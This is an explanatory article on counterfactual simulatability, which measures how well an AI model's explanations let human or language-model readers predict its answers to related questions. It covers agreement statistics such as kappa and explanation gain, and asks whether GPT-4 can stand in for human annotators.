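# Language models as stand-ins for human readers in the evaluation of explanations

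## What does a simulator do, and why use a language model as one?

Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation of one answer by an AI model lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. It is based on the idea that explanations should help people form an accurate picture of how a model behaves, because people use that picture to decide when to trust the model. If a person reads a model's reasons for one answer and then predicts its next answer wrongly, the explanation has left them with a false picture, however sensible it sounded. Researchers can test for this by showing a reader the explanation, asking for predictions and comparing them with what the model does.

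A *simulator* predicts how the model under test, the *explained model*, will answer related questions, called *counterfactuals*. The simulator can be a person (a human simulator) or a language model (a model simulator), which is a system such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that takes in text and produces text. The original design used people, but many studies now use language models because people are slow and expensive. The scores from those studies describe human understanding only to the extent that the language model predicts what a person would have predicted.

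### One evaluation, step by step

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2024) developed the procedure for explanations written in ordinary language. Its running example uses the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" from StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. GPT-4 answers "yes" and gives an explanation that a reader would find reasonable, which is roughly this: Casablanca is in Morocco, people in this Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork, and a BLT contains bacon, which is pork.

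Next, a language model uses the explanation to write counterfactuals, which are new questions such as whether pork belly is hard to find in the city, whether a pepperoni pizza is, and whether a café is easy to find. The simulator has the original question, GPT-4's answer and the explanation, and predicts GPT-4's answer to each new question. It predicts "yes" for pork belly and, by the same reasoning, for pepperoni pizza. An explanation about pork has no bearing on the café, so the simulator abstains, meaning it reports that the explanation does not allow a prediction.

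GPT-4 then answers the counterfactuals itself. It answers "no" to the one about pork belly, so the simulator's "yes" counts as a wrong prediction. This lowers the explanation's score, even though every statement in the explanation may be true.

The resulting score is *simulation precision*. Let $C$ be the set of counterfactuals written for one explanation, $h(x')$ the simulator's prediction on a counterfactual $x'$, $o(x')$ the explained model's actual answer, and $\bot$ an abstention. The predictable counterfactuals are those on which the simulator did not abstain, and precision is the share of them that it got right:

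$$C^* = \{x' \in C : h(x') \neq \bot\}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction and answer match and 0 otherwise. In the Casablanca case, $C^*$ contains the pork belly and pepperoni questions. The prediction and answer don't match on pork belly, so precision is one half if GPT-4 answers "yes" on pepperoni and zero if it answers "no". The café question doesn't affect precision.

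The simulator therefore affects the score twice, first by deciding which questions stay in $C^*$ and then by predicting their answers. A simulator that abstains on every doubtful case may produce a higher precision than one that guesses, even for the same explanation. Abstention is common. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write questions whose answers a reader could confidently guess, but only 58.7% of the pooled questions were predictable on StrategyQA and 78.5% on their other dataset, Stanford Human Preference (SHP), in which the explained model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Because precision does not measure how wide a range of questions an explanation covers, they added a second measure, *simulation generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between pairs of predictable counterfactuals.

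On a yes/no task, blind guessing would give a precision of about 50%. With human simulators on StrategyQA, GPT-4's explanations scored 81.1% when it wrote its reasoning before the answer and 83.9% when it explained the answer afterwards. Explanations that people wrote for their own answers scored 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4's on the same questions. Chen and colleagues also checked that precision falls when explanations are bad, by taking questions that a model had answered correctly and making it argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision dropped from 83.4% to 38.2%. It should fall below chance in this test, because readers who followed the forced arguments expected the wrong answers.

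### Why the reader was a person

If any predictor could serve as the simulator, the best possible explanation of a model would be a printout of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A machine could run those numbers and predict every answer, but a person would learn nothing from looking at them. Chen and colleagues used this case to separate simulatability from *faithfulness*, which is the consistency of an explanation with the model's own decision process. Researchers have usually tested faithfulness by training a black-box model to predict the outputs from the explanations. Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as the special case in which the predictor has to be human, and they chose it because people are the ones who must use the explanation.

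The test needs people to make predictions, because the evidence suggests that rating explanations, though quicker, is not an adequate substitute. Chen and colleagues collected ratings of plausibility (whether an explanation is factually right and justifies its answer) and found a correlation of only 0.012 with simulation precision, whereas the raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, had also found no evidence that users' ratings of an explanation predicted whether it would help them foresee a model's behaviour, although their confidence intervals did not rule out a modest link.

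### Prediction as a judgement of entailment

People predict in different ways. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the explained model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, and explains that monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. The counterfactual is "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some annotators considered this predictable, since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans to answer such questions. Others abstained because the explanation doesn't give a lifespan for turtles or sharks. Both readings are reasonable, but they put different questions into $C^*$.

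To reduce disagreement, Chen and colleagues recast the task as judging whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, entails a particular answer to the counterfactual. The simulator abstains if it does not, and two rules apply if it does.

1. Keep to the explanation, even where it is wrong. From "Omnivores can use chopsticks" it follows that the model will answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. From "Omnivores can eat meat" nothing follows about chopsticks.
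2. Use human knowledge for whatever the explanation leaves out. One explanation gives the height of Olympus Mons, the Martian volcano, as 22 kilometres and concludes that its top would stick out of the Mariana Trench. Asked about the Japan Trench, annotators were to look up the depth (around 8 kilometres) and predict "yes".

The second rule is a compromise. A model with the mistaken belief that pigs are not omnivores could answer "no" about the chopsticks and be consistent with its explanation, but the answer would count as a miss. Chen and colleagues accepted this because testing the explained model's knowledge for each counterfactual would take too long. As a result, precision partly measures whether the explained model shares the reader's background knowledge.

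The rules don't settle the turtle question either. Annotators first had to judge whether the explanation "directly helps" with the new question, and only then apply the rules. In their instructions, the volcano's height was an example of direct help. A claim that citrus trees grow in Ulaanbaatar was an example of no help in answering whether palm trees grow there. The monkey explanation falls somewhere between these examples, because it provides a usable method but none of the needed facts. Annotators had to answer at least 9 of 11 exam questions correctly and could ask the researchers questions over Slack. Even so, agreement among them was only moderate on StrategyQA and fair on SHP, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the subjectivity of the task.

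The prompt for the model simulator keeps most of this. In the StrategyQA version, the explained model is called "a robot". The simulator reads the robot's first answer and must decide whether it directly helps with guessing the answer to the follow-up. If it doesn't, the simulator writes a set sentence saying that it cannot guess. The instruction states the first rule explicitly, telling the simulator to stick to the robot's claims "even if its reasoning and claims are wrong". The second rule is shown only through seven worked examples, four of which end in a prediction and three in an abstention.

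In one worked example that combines both rules, the robot has claimed that an elephant weighs about 1 pound and so could not easily defeat a 20-pound macaque. The question is then whether an elephant can defeat a tiger. The predicted answer is "no", based on the robot's absurd weight for an elephant and the true weight of a tiger (300 to 500 pounds), which comes from general knowledge. In another example, the robot's explanation mentions Marco Rubio's Christianity, and the question is whether Barack Obama is a Christian. A language model could easily answer that from memory, but the worked response is to abstain because the explanation contains nothing about Obama.

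The human and model simulators worked from similar but not identical instructions. People received the second rule in words, could use a search engine, and picked one of three options. The model wrote out its reasoning before its prediction. On SHP, it was instructed to rely "solely" on the robot's earlier choice and explanation, and to abstain unless it could guess confidently, while people could mark the robot as equally likely to choose either reply. These differences in wording and format might explain some of any gap between human and model predictions.

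### From hired readers to prompted models

The main reason to replace human simulators with a language model is cost. Chen and colleagues generated ten counterfactuals for each StrategyQA explanation and had three annotators judge every one, so each explanation took thirty judgements. They paid about 60 cents per judgement, or roughly 18 dollars an hour. One explanation therefore cost about 18 dollars, and comparing four explanation systems on one question cost about 72 dollars, excluding the exam and the support over Slack. They therefore tried language models as simulators. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they used it for the main SHP experiments. For StrategyQA they kept human simulators to be sure that their conclusions held for people, and they still treated human judgement as the gold standard.

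Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described simulation tests with human subjects in 2017. Hase and Bansal later ran a careful set of these tests, in which 32 trained undergraduates, paid 15 dollars an hour, gave 2,166 responses on five methods of explaining classifiers of film reviews and income records. Participants predicted first without explanations and then with them. They had to predict on every input, so that a method could not look good by covering a few easy cases. Chen and colleagues later allowed abstention. Hase and Bansal found a clear benefit in very few settings, and their confidence intervals were wide. Collecting more responses would have narrowed the intervals but cost more money.

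In the same year, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a trained model in place of a human reader. They fine-tuned T5, a modest-sized language model, to predict the explained model's outputs, and scored explanations by how much they raised its accuracy, with a correction for explanations that reveal the answer. To check the substitute, three of the researchers did the simulator's task themselves. They needed 1,800 responses to cover 600 data points, less than 1% of the data. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, generalised the approach to simulated user studies. They trained a separate agent on each kind of information a study might show participants, so that researchers could screen out unpromising explanations before hiring anyone. They meant these simulations to inform human studies,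 not replace them, and warned against reading an agent's accuracy as the accuracy a person would reach.

A trained proxy learns from many examples of the explained model's behaviour. It mainly detects whether an explanation contains predictive information that a learner can extract, so it comes closer to testing faithfulness than to testing what a person would understand. Prompted language models look like a better substitute for a person because they need no training on the explained model, read the same English as a person does, and can follow nearly the same instructions. They can also make far more predictions than a user study can collect. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated their tests over 50 random seeds with 20 predictions each. This gave about a thousand predictions per experimental setting, nearly half of what Hase and Bansal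 collected in their entire study. They too gave cost as the reason for automation, and cautioned that changing the simulator changes what the test evaluates.

The definition of simulatability has begun to include language models, as practice already does. Chen and colleagues (2024) defined it as faithfulness with the predictor restricted to humans. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, allow the predictor to be a human or a language-model judge, although they ran their own experiments with both. The wider definition makes a model simulator a legitimate reader automatically, whereas Chen and colleagues treated its legitimacy as something to establish by comparison with people.

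## How would we know that a model predicts as human readers do?

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a simulator by checking how often it made the same predictions as people. Researchers could also check whether a model is right as often as people are, whether explanations improve its predictions as much as they improve people's, or whether its scores rank explanation methods the same way. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another, so the right test depends on what the researchers want to conclude. In the table, an *item* is one prediction about one counterfactual.

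| What must match between model and human simulators | A conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|
| The prediction on each item | This explanation misleads people about this question |
| Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right | People predict the explained model correctly 80% of the time |
| Explanation gain | Reading the explanation makes people better at predicting |
| The ranking of explanations | Method A explains better to people than method B |

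If a model agreed perfectly with people on every item, with and without the explanation, the other three matches would be guaranteed. But even two people don't agree perfectly, and without perfect agreement each match needs its own evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that people predict correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with it. A model simulator that goes from 80% to 95% has the same gain as people but much higher accuracy. Another that goes from 74% to 75% matches human accuracy with the explanation, but researchers who used it would conclude that the explanation is almost useless.

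A developer who only wants to pick the better of two explanation methods can use a model simulator that scores both 15 points too high, because the order stays the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also use the scores from model simulators as a training signal for better explanations. This would require the simulator to agree with human readers on individual items, because training would reward explanations one at a time and could otherwise favour those that only a model simulator can use.

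Accuracy matters whenever someone treats a score as a fact about people or compares scores from different readers. Chen and colleagues found an average precision of 79.8% on StrategyQA and 89.0% on SHP, although the explained models did worse on SHP (66.7% correct, against 75.9%). They concluded that explanations on easier tasks are not necessarily more precise. But people made the predictions on StrategyQA, while GPT-4 made them on SHP. Unless GPT-4 predicts about as accurately as people, some of the nine-point difference may come from the change of reader.

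### Agreement on single items

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two simulators make the same prediction. Some of it is luck, since two people who tossed coins would agree on half of all yes/no items. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two simulators answered independently, each with their own overall rate of "yes". If those rates are $a$ and $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

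If two simulators agree on 60% of items and each predicts "yes" half the time, chance agreement is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. Kappa is then $(0.60 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.20$, which is weak agreement. If they still agree on 60% of items but each predicts "yes" 70% of the time, chance agreement rises to $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Kappa falls to $(0.60 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58)$, or about 0.05, which is almost no agreement beyond chance.

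Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, make kappa more concrete by imagining two readers, one of whom copies the other's answer on some share of items and answers independently on the rest. When both readers have the same overall rate of "yes", kappa equals the share of copied answers. So if a model copied a person's answer on one item in five and answered independently on the rest, a study would find a kappa of 0.20.

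Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the explained model answers "yes" to most counterfactuals, and both simulators have correctly worked this out. If each predicts "yes" 90% of the time and they agree on 85% of items, kappa is only 0.17. With balanced answers, the same 85% would give 0.70. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes this as a failure to credit expertise, because kappa's correction for chance depends only on how often raters use each answer, not why. Kappas from two datasets are therefore hard to compare without the raw agreement and the rates of "yes".

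When simulators can answer "cannot tell," researchers can treat that as a third answer and sum the chance agreement over all three, or they can drop every question on which either simulator abstained. Dropping them hides disagreement about which questions the explanation covers. Two simulators might agree on every question they both attempt but mostly attempt different ones, and their precision scores would then be computed on different sets of questions.

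Sample size limits what a small difference in kappa can show. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of readers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. In a study of that size, a difference of a few hundredths between human–human and human–model agreement could easily be noise.

### What accuracy reveals about agreement

Two readers who are each right on 63% of yes/no items may agree on all of them, or on as few as 26%. Accuracy counts the errors but does not show where they fall. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, worked out the limits while comparing people with image classifiers. If a human is right with frequency $p_h$ and a model with frequency $p_m$, then

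$$|p_h + p_m - 1| \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |p_h - p_m|$$

and if their errors are independent, the expected agreement is $p_h p_m + (1-p_h)(1-p_m)$. These formulas apply directly to yes/no predictions without abstentions. There is only one wrong answer to each item, so two readers who are both wrong have made the same prediction.

Suppose a human is right on 63% of items and a model on 80%. The table shows possible breakdowns of these figures, as percentages of items.

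| How the errors fall | Both right | Only the model right | Only the human right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human also makes every error that the model makes | 63 | 17 | 0 | 20 | 83 |
| Errors are independent | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 57.8 |
| They share no errors | 43 | 37 | 20 | 0 | 43 |

Agreement can range from 0.43 to 0.83, and is 0.58 if the errors are independent. In every row, the items only the model gets right minus the items only the human gets right come to 17, the gap in accuracy. The difference always equals the gap because each reader's accuracy is the share both get right plus the share only that reader gets right, and the common part cancels. Disagreement is the sum of the two shares that only one reader gets right. Comparing accuracies alone gives the difference between these shares but not their sum, so it can't distinguish 17 minus 0,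 where agreement is 0.83, from 37 minus 20, where it is 0.43.

Items that the model gets right and the human reader gets wrong are worrying, because each counts as a success for the explanation when the model is the simulator but would have counted as a failure in a study with that reader.

Geirhos and colleagues also use kappa, but they apply it to whether each answer was right rather than to the answer itself, and call the result *error consistency*. The two measures can differ on the same data, which matters when reading published figures. Suppose the human and model above agree on 60% of items and each predicts "yes" half the time. Cohen's kappa on their predictions is 0.20, as before. Their error consistency is only 0.05, because readers with accuracies of 0.63 and 0.80 would agree on 57.8% of items even if their errors were unrelated. Most of the 0.20 arises because both predict the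 explained model fairly well, so it is hardly evidence that they make errors on the same items.

In the image experiments, people and machines mostly made errors on different images. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between people but only 0.07 between people and a neural network called ResNet-50. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network with a different design, it was 0.71. The gap between people and networks is partly due to their difference in accuracy. People were right on about 78% of these pictures and both networks on 18%, and with accuracies that far apart, error consistency can't exceed roughly 0.12. Klein and colleagues raise this objection to such comparisons in general, but they still find a broad difference between humans and machines in their reanalysis. The high agreement between the networks is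 a reason to be cautious about studies that average over several model simulators, because averaging removes the quirks of individual models but not a way of reading that the models may share and people don't have.

### When agreement is enough to preserve a ranking

The accuracy of a model and of human readers only loosely limits how often their predictions agree. But the gap between their accuracies can't be larger than the share of items on which their predictions differ. If a model agrees with people on 90% of items for each of two explanation methods, its score for each method is within 10 points of the human score, so it can't reverse the order of two methods that people score more than 20 points apart.

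A moderately good stand-in is enough for crude comparisons. It would preserve the 45-point difference that Chen and colleagues found in a check where they forced a model to argue for answers it had rejected. Differences between real methods are often much smaller. On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 77.3% when the reasoning came before the answer and 76.8% when it came after. Even a stand-in that agreed with human readers 99% of the time might not rank two methods half a point apart in the same order as they do.

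Matching the human ordering is also stronger evidence when there are more methods to order. A random ordering of two methods matches the human one half the time, so a match is very weak evidence. With four methods, a random ordering matches in only 1 case out of 24. Even then, a match means little if the human scores are so close that a second group of people might have ordered the methods differently.

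### Why it proves little to exceed human agreement

Since people disagree with each other, an obvious standard for a model simulator is whether it agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. On SHP, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than that, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that its annotations were less noisy than human ones. They may be right about the noise, but a model can be consistent in a different way from people.

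An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that for each yes/no item, a careful human reader would make one particular prediction from the explanation. Real people slip at random and make the opposite prediction on 15% of items. Two people agree when neither slips or both do, which happens on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of items. A model never slips at random, but it systematically makes the opposite prediction to the careful reader on 8% of items. It agrees with each person on $0.92 \times 0.85 + 0.08 \times 0.15 = 79.4\%$ of items. The model therefore agrees with people almost five points more often than they agree with each other, even though careful readers would disagree with it on that 8%.

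How much this disagreement matters depends on which items it affects. Suppose it affects exactly the items where the explanation misleads people. The explanation leads a careful reader to expect "yes", the explained model answers "no", and the model simulator predicts "no", perhaps because it was trained on the subject. Careful readers would be right on 92% of items, and the simulator would be right on all of them. A study that relied on this simulator would rate the explanations as perfect and miss every misleading one, even though the simulator agreed with people more than people agreed with each other.

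Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed in a large set of simulations that a model can exceed the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy and apply different rules. Different rules can produce this result even without noise. Chen and colleagues' annotators split on the turtle question, where some predicted and others abstained. If 60% of people predict on such items and 40% abstain, and those who predict all give the same answer, two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A model that always gives the majority response agrees with a random person 60% of the time. It exceeds human agreement but represents only one of the two groups.

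Pooling several people's predictions reduces the noise, but as *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out, a pooled label is still not the true answer. In the invented case, a majority vote of three people matches the careful reading on 93.9% of items. The model agrees with that vote on 86.9% of items, still more often than a fourth person would (80.7%), and both of these figures are higher than before.

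The items where people agree with each other but not with the model are more revealing. *Beyond correlation* (2024) studies this kind of split by separating items according to how uncertain the human labels are. In the invented case, three people unanimously contradict the model on 61% of the items where it is systematically wrong, but on only 0.3% of the rest. In a sample of 400 items, about 21 would show this pattern, and all but about one of those would be systematic errors. An overall agreement figure mixes them with hundreds of items where someone merely slipped.

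### Raw and normalised explanation gain

Neither agreement nor accuracy after reading shows what the explanation contributed. A simulator might have made the same predictions without it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) identifies this as a general difficulty with simulatability, since it is hard to ensure that people predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world. The remedy is a no-explanation baseline, in which the simulator sees the original question, the explained model's answer and the counterfactual, but not the explanation. The *raw gain* is the difference in accuracy:

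$$\text{raw gain} = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

A reader who predicts well without an explanation has less room to improve with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used a weaker and a stronger language model as simulators, and the average raw gain was about 0.30 for the weaker and 0.15 for the stronger. On questions that included extra background facts, the stronger model was right 62.7% of the time without the explanation and the weaker one 40.5%, so an explanation could add at most 37.3 points for the stronger model and 59.5 for the weaker. The stronger model's smaller gain does not necessarily mean that it made less use of the explanations.

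Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust for this by dividing the raw gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised gain is the share of the gap between the baseline and perfect prediction that the explanation closes. It is 1 if the explanation makes every prediction right, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes predictions worse. For example, a weak reader who goes from 50% to 65% and a strong reader who goes from 80% to 86% both have a normalised gain of 0.30, although their raw gains are 15 and 6 points.

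The choice of measure changes how large an effect looks. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 explained models on 7,000 pairs of questions and counterfactuals, mostly built from records such as patient data and employee profiles, with five language models as simulators. Raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. In the best results, which they describe as explanations fixing about a third of wrong predictions, that third is the net reduction in errors after counting any new ones. In the illustration above, the strong reader could have corrected eight errors per hundred items and made two new ones. For the ten explained models whose figures they list, all five simulators were wrong on roughly 6% to 15% of items after reading the explanation.

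Normalised gain is unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect, because the denominator is tiny. With 100 items and a baseline of 98%, one extra correct prediction produces a normalised gain of 50%. The maximum of 100% may also be out of reach, because nobody can fully predict a model whose answers to the same question vary. Mayne and colleagues estimated the attainable maximum for two explained models by having them answer repeatedly. Qwen3-32B had a normalised gain of 35.6% out of an attainable 77.8%, and Gemma-3-27B had 34.9% out of 91.0%. The two scores are almost equal, but they are about 46% and 38% of what was attainable.

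When a model simulator stands in for people, raw and normalised gain can give different answers about which of the two benefits more from an explanation. Suppose an explanation raises people's accuracy from 55% to 64% and a model's from 80% to 86%. People have the larger raw gain (9 points against 6), but the model has the larger normalised gain (0.30 against 0.20). A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report that the model understates the benefit to people or that it exaggerates it. Publishing all four accuracies would let others calculate both measures.

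## How closely have model simulators agreed with human ones?

In 2023, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions matched those of human simulators about as well as the humans' predictions matched each other on both of their tasks. On one task, however, the humans agreed so little with each other that matching their level of agreement was a low standard.

### GPT-4 and the hired annotators

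Chen and colleagues hired human annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three annotators who had passed the qualification exam made predictions for each counterfactual. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between each language model and each person, averaged the results, and compared them with the average kappa between people.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
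|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| SHP (the more helpful of two replies) | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.018 below the human level on StrategyQA and 0.031 above it on SHP. GPT-3.5 was far below the human level on both, and its agreement on SHP was barely above chance. The favourable result for GPT-4 therefore does not extend to language models in general.

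The figures in the original table are plain kappas, although the caption in both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference version describes them as agreement with humans "divided by the average IAA between humans" (IAA is inter-annotator agreement). They can't be ratios, because human–human agreement divided by itself would be 1, not 0.504 or 0.265, and Chen and colleagues treat them as plain kappas in the main text of both versions. The true ratios for GPT-4 are 0.96 on StrategyQA and 1.12 on SHP. A reader who mistook its SHP kappa of 0.296 for a ratio would think that GPT-4 reached less than a third of the human level, when it slightly exceeded it.

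GPT-4's differences from the human level are both too small to mean much. Chen and colleagues used 1,532 counterfactuals in a related check. If the kappas come from the same set, the simulations by Klein and colleagues imply a 95% confidence interval about 0.1 wide for a single pair of readers. Averaging over several annotators would narrow the interval, but it is also widened because up to ten counterfactuals share one explanation and so aren't independent. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.147 on StrategyQA and 0.238 on SHP) is too large to dismiss as sampling error.

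People probably agreed less on SHP because the explanations depend more on the reader's taste. In one of the examples that Chen and colleagues used to show the explained model what to write, the preferred reply "explores various arguments around the topic and is thus more comprehensive". To predict the model's choice between two replies to a different post, a reader has to decide which is more comprehensive. Explanations on StrategyQA more often contain a fact that settles the new question.

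### Replacing people where they agreed least

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 for SHP and kept people for StrategyQA, so a model replaced people on the task where people agreed least. There is a practical case for this, since annotators who often contradict each other give unreliable measurements. But their disagreement also makes it hard to establish what a good substitute for them would predict.

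The SHP scores should therefore be treated with some caution. If predictions were evenly split between the two replies and nobody abstained, a kappa of 0.296 would mean that GPT-4 and a person made the same prediction on about 65% of items. The precision calculated from GPT-4's predictions could then differ by up to 35 points from the precision calculated from that person's. The differences Chen and colleagues report on SHP are much smaller. For example, GPT-4's explanations scored 6.5 points higher on average than GPT-3.5's. Human simulators found a similar difference of 5.5 points on StrategyQA, which gives the SHP result some indirect support.

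The comparison between reasoning written before the answer and explanations written after it has no such support. Explanations written afterwards scored about 1.2 points higher on average on StrategyQA, with human simulators, but 1.3 points lower on SHP, with GPT-4 as the simulator. (These directions follow from the table of results; the paper's text gives the opposite ones.) Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is no clear difference. Even if the change in direction between the two tasks were real, we could not tell from their data whether the new task or the new simulator caused it, because both changed.

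### Was GPT-4 less noisy than the annotators?

Chen and colleagues inferred that GPT-4 was less noisy than people, though the conference version limits this inference to SHP. GPT-4's higher kappa alone doesn't establish that, but the kappas allow a rough estimate of how much less noisy it could have been.

Take the careful reader from the earlier invented example, but let the model depart from the careful reading at random, as people do. If the two possible predictions are equally common, and people depart with probability $e_h$ and the model with probability $e_m$, then

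$$\kappa_{\text{human–human}} = (1-2e_h)^2, \qquad \kappa_{\text{human–model}} = (1-2e_h)(1-2e_m)$$

Solving these equations with the published kappas gives the following departure rates.

| Task | A person | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| SHP | 24.3% | 21.3% |

Even on assumptions that favour the inference, GPT-4 is only three points less noisy than a person on SHP, and it is slightly noisier on StrategyQA. A simulator that never departed from the careful reading would have a kappa of about 0.51 with individual people on SHP. GPT-4's kappa is 0.296, much closer to the 0.265 that another annotator would score. A majority vote of three annotators would depart from the careful reading on only 14.8% of SHP items, so pooling the three people's predictions would have reduced the noise more than switching to GPT-4, though it would not have saved any money.

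The calculation also assumes that GPT-4's departures are random, but consistent ones could produce the same kappas. Random departures add noise to the scores of all explanations, while consistent ones can favour one kind of explanation over another. Giving GPT-4 the same items several times would help to distinguish them, since random departures would change from run to run and a prediction that contradicts most people every time is not noise.

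The conference version adds a second check, which tests whether GPT-4 agrees more with people on counterfactuals where people agree more with each other. The correlation across the 1,532 counterfactuals was 0.398. Chen and colleagues call this strong and take it as a sign that GPT-4 shares some behavioural patterns with human simulators.

A correlation of this size can arise even if the model and the annotators have no shared sense of which items are difficult. For example, a model might match the majority of three annotators' yes/no predictions 80% of the time, whether the annotators are unanimous or split two to one. Its average agreement with them would then be 80% on unanimous items and 60% on split items, where it agrees with either two annotators or one. If 60% of items are unanimous, which is roughly what a kappa of 0.5 implies, the resulting correlation is 0.29. For a model that matches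 the majority 90% of the time, it is 0.48. The observed 0.398 falls between these values, so it adds little to the kappas, which already showed that GPT-4 matches the majority more often than chance.

### The control with forced explanations

When the explained model had to argue for answers it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Both figures come from human simulators. The results table doesn't name the simulator, but the questions came from StrategyQA, and Chen and colleagues say they used people for all experiments on that dataset. The control therefore validates the procedure with human readers, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 would have been misled to the same degree.

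GPT-4 might have been misled by the forced explanations as people were, since its prompt told it to follow the explained model's claims even when they were wrong. But if it sometimes used its own knowledge of the right answers instead, it would have predicted the explained model better than people did, and the forced explanations would have scored above 38.2%. A model simulator could probably still tell normal explanations from forced ones, because the gap between their scores is so large. Its score for the forced ones would show how far it can be misled in the way people are.

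### When no single output can be predicted

Both of Chen and colleagues' tasks have two possible answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to tasks in which the explained model writes text. The model summarised news articles in one task and gave suggestions in reply to medical questions from a Taiwanese health website in the other. No reader could predict the exact wording of a summary. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader can rule out summaries that omit it, but many others remain possible.

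Limpijankit and colleagues therefore replaced the prediction with a checklist. A language model first splits the explanation into separate units of information. The annotator, who can be a person or a model, then makes two kinds of judgement:

1. Does each unit appear in the counterfactual, which here is a new article or a new medical question? The counterfactual counts as predictable only if they all do.
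2. Does each unit appear in the text that the explained model wrote in response?

Precision for one counterfactual is the share of units found in the response. If $E$ is the set of units in the explanation and $M(x')$ is the explained model's response to the counterfactual $x'$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{a \in E : a \text{ appears in } M(x')\}|}{|E|}$$

The medical task needs a small change because a symptom in the question doesn't have to reappear in the advice. The language model sorts the units into patient details, which the annotator looks for in the new question, and suggestions, which the annotator looks for in the reply.

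In one of the paper's examples, the explanation mentions persistent nasal discharge, frequent sneezing and symptoms lasting more than three months. It suggests endoscopy and imaging, a test for bacterial infection, and a nasal washer with saline solution. The counterfactual comes from someone who has had congestion, a constant runny nose and sneezing fits for "the last few months". All three patient details count as present in the counterfactual, so it is predictable. The explained model's reply recommends an antihistamine and, for severe congestion, a saline nasal spray. Only one of the explanation's three suggestions, the saline one, counts as present in the reply, so precision is one third.

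Even this example requires some judgement. A spray is not quite a washer, and "the last few months" may not be more than three. The annotators' instructions were to match flexibly and not to require the same wording, but two people could still disagree about what counts as a match.

Chen and colleagues' simulators had to predict the explained model's answer before seeing it, but the annotators in this design only read the response and check it against a list. The expectation comes from a fixed rule that whatever the explanation treats as important should appear in the response if it is present in the new input. High agreement would show that a language model checks texts for listed content much as a person does, which is a narrower skill than forming the expectation a person would form from an explanation.

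### How well GPT-4 Turbo matched the students

The human annotators were two groups of three students from Columbia University's natural language processing lab, one group for each task. They needed no medical knowledge, since the study was about ordinary users seeking quick advice. The model annotator was GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 from late 2023. It had also written the explanations it was judging, and a separate concern is that a model may not read its own explanations as a person would. The average kappas were as follows.

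| Task | Two students | A student and GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Medical suggestions | 0.74 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 Turbo's agreement was above the human level on news and below it on medical suggestions. The human figures for each task come from only six explanations that all three students judged, each with three counterfactuals, which makes 18 pairs. The plan was to annotate 15 explanations of each type (reasoning before the output or an explanation after it) per task. For each type, all three students judged the same three explanations, and each student judged four more alone.

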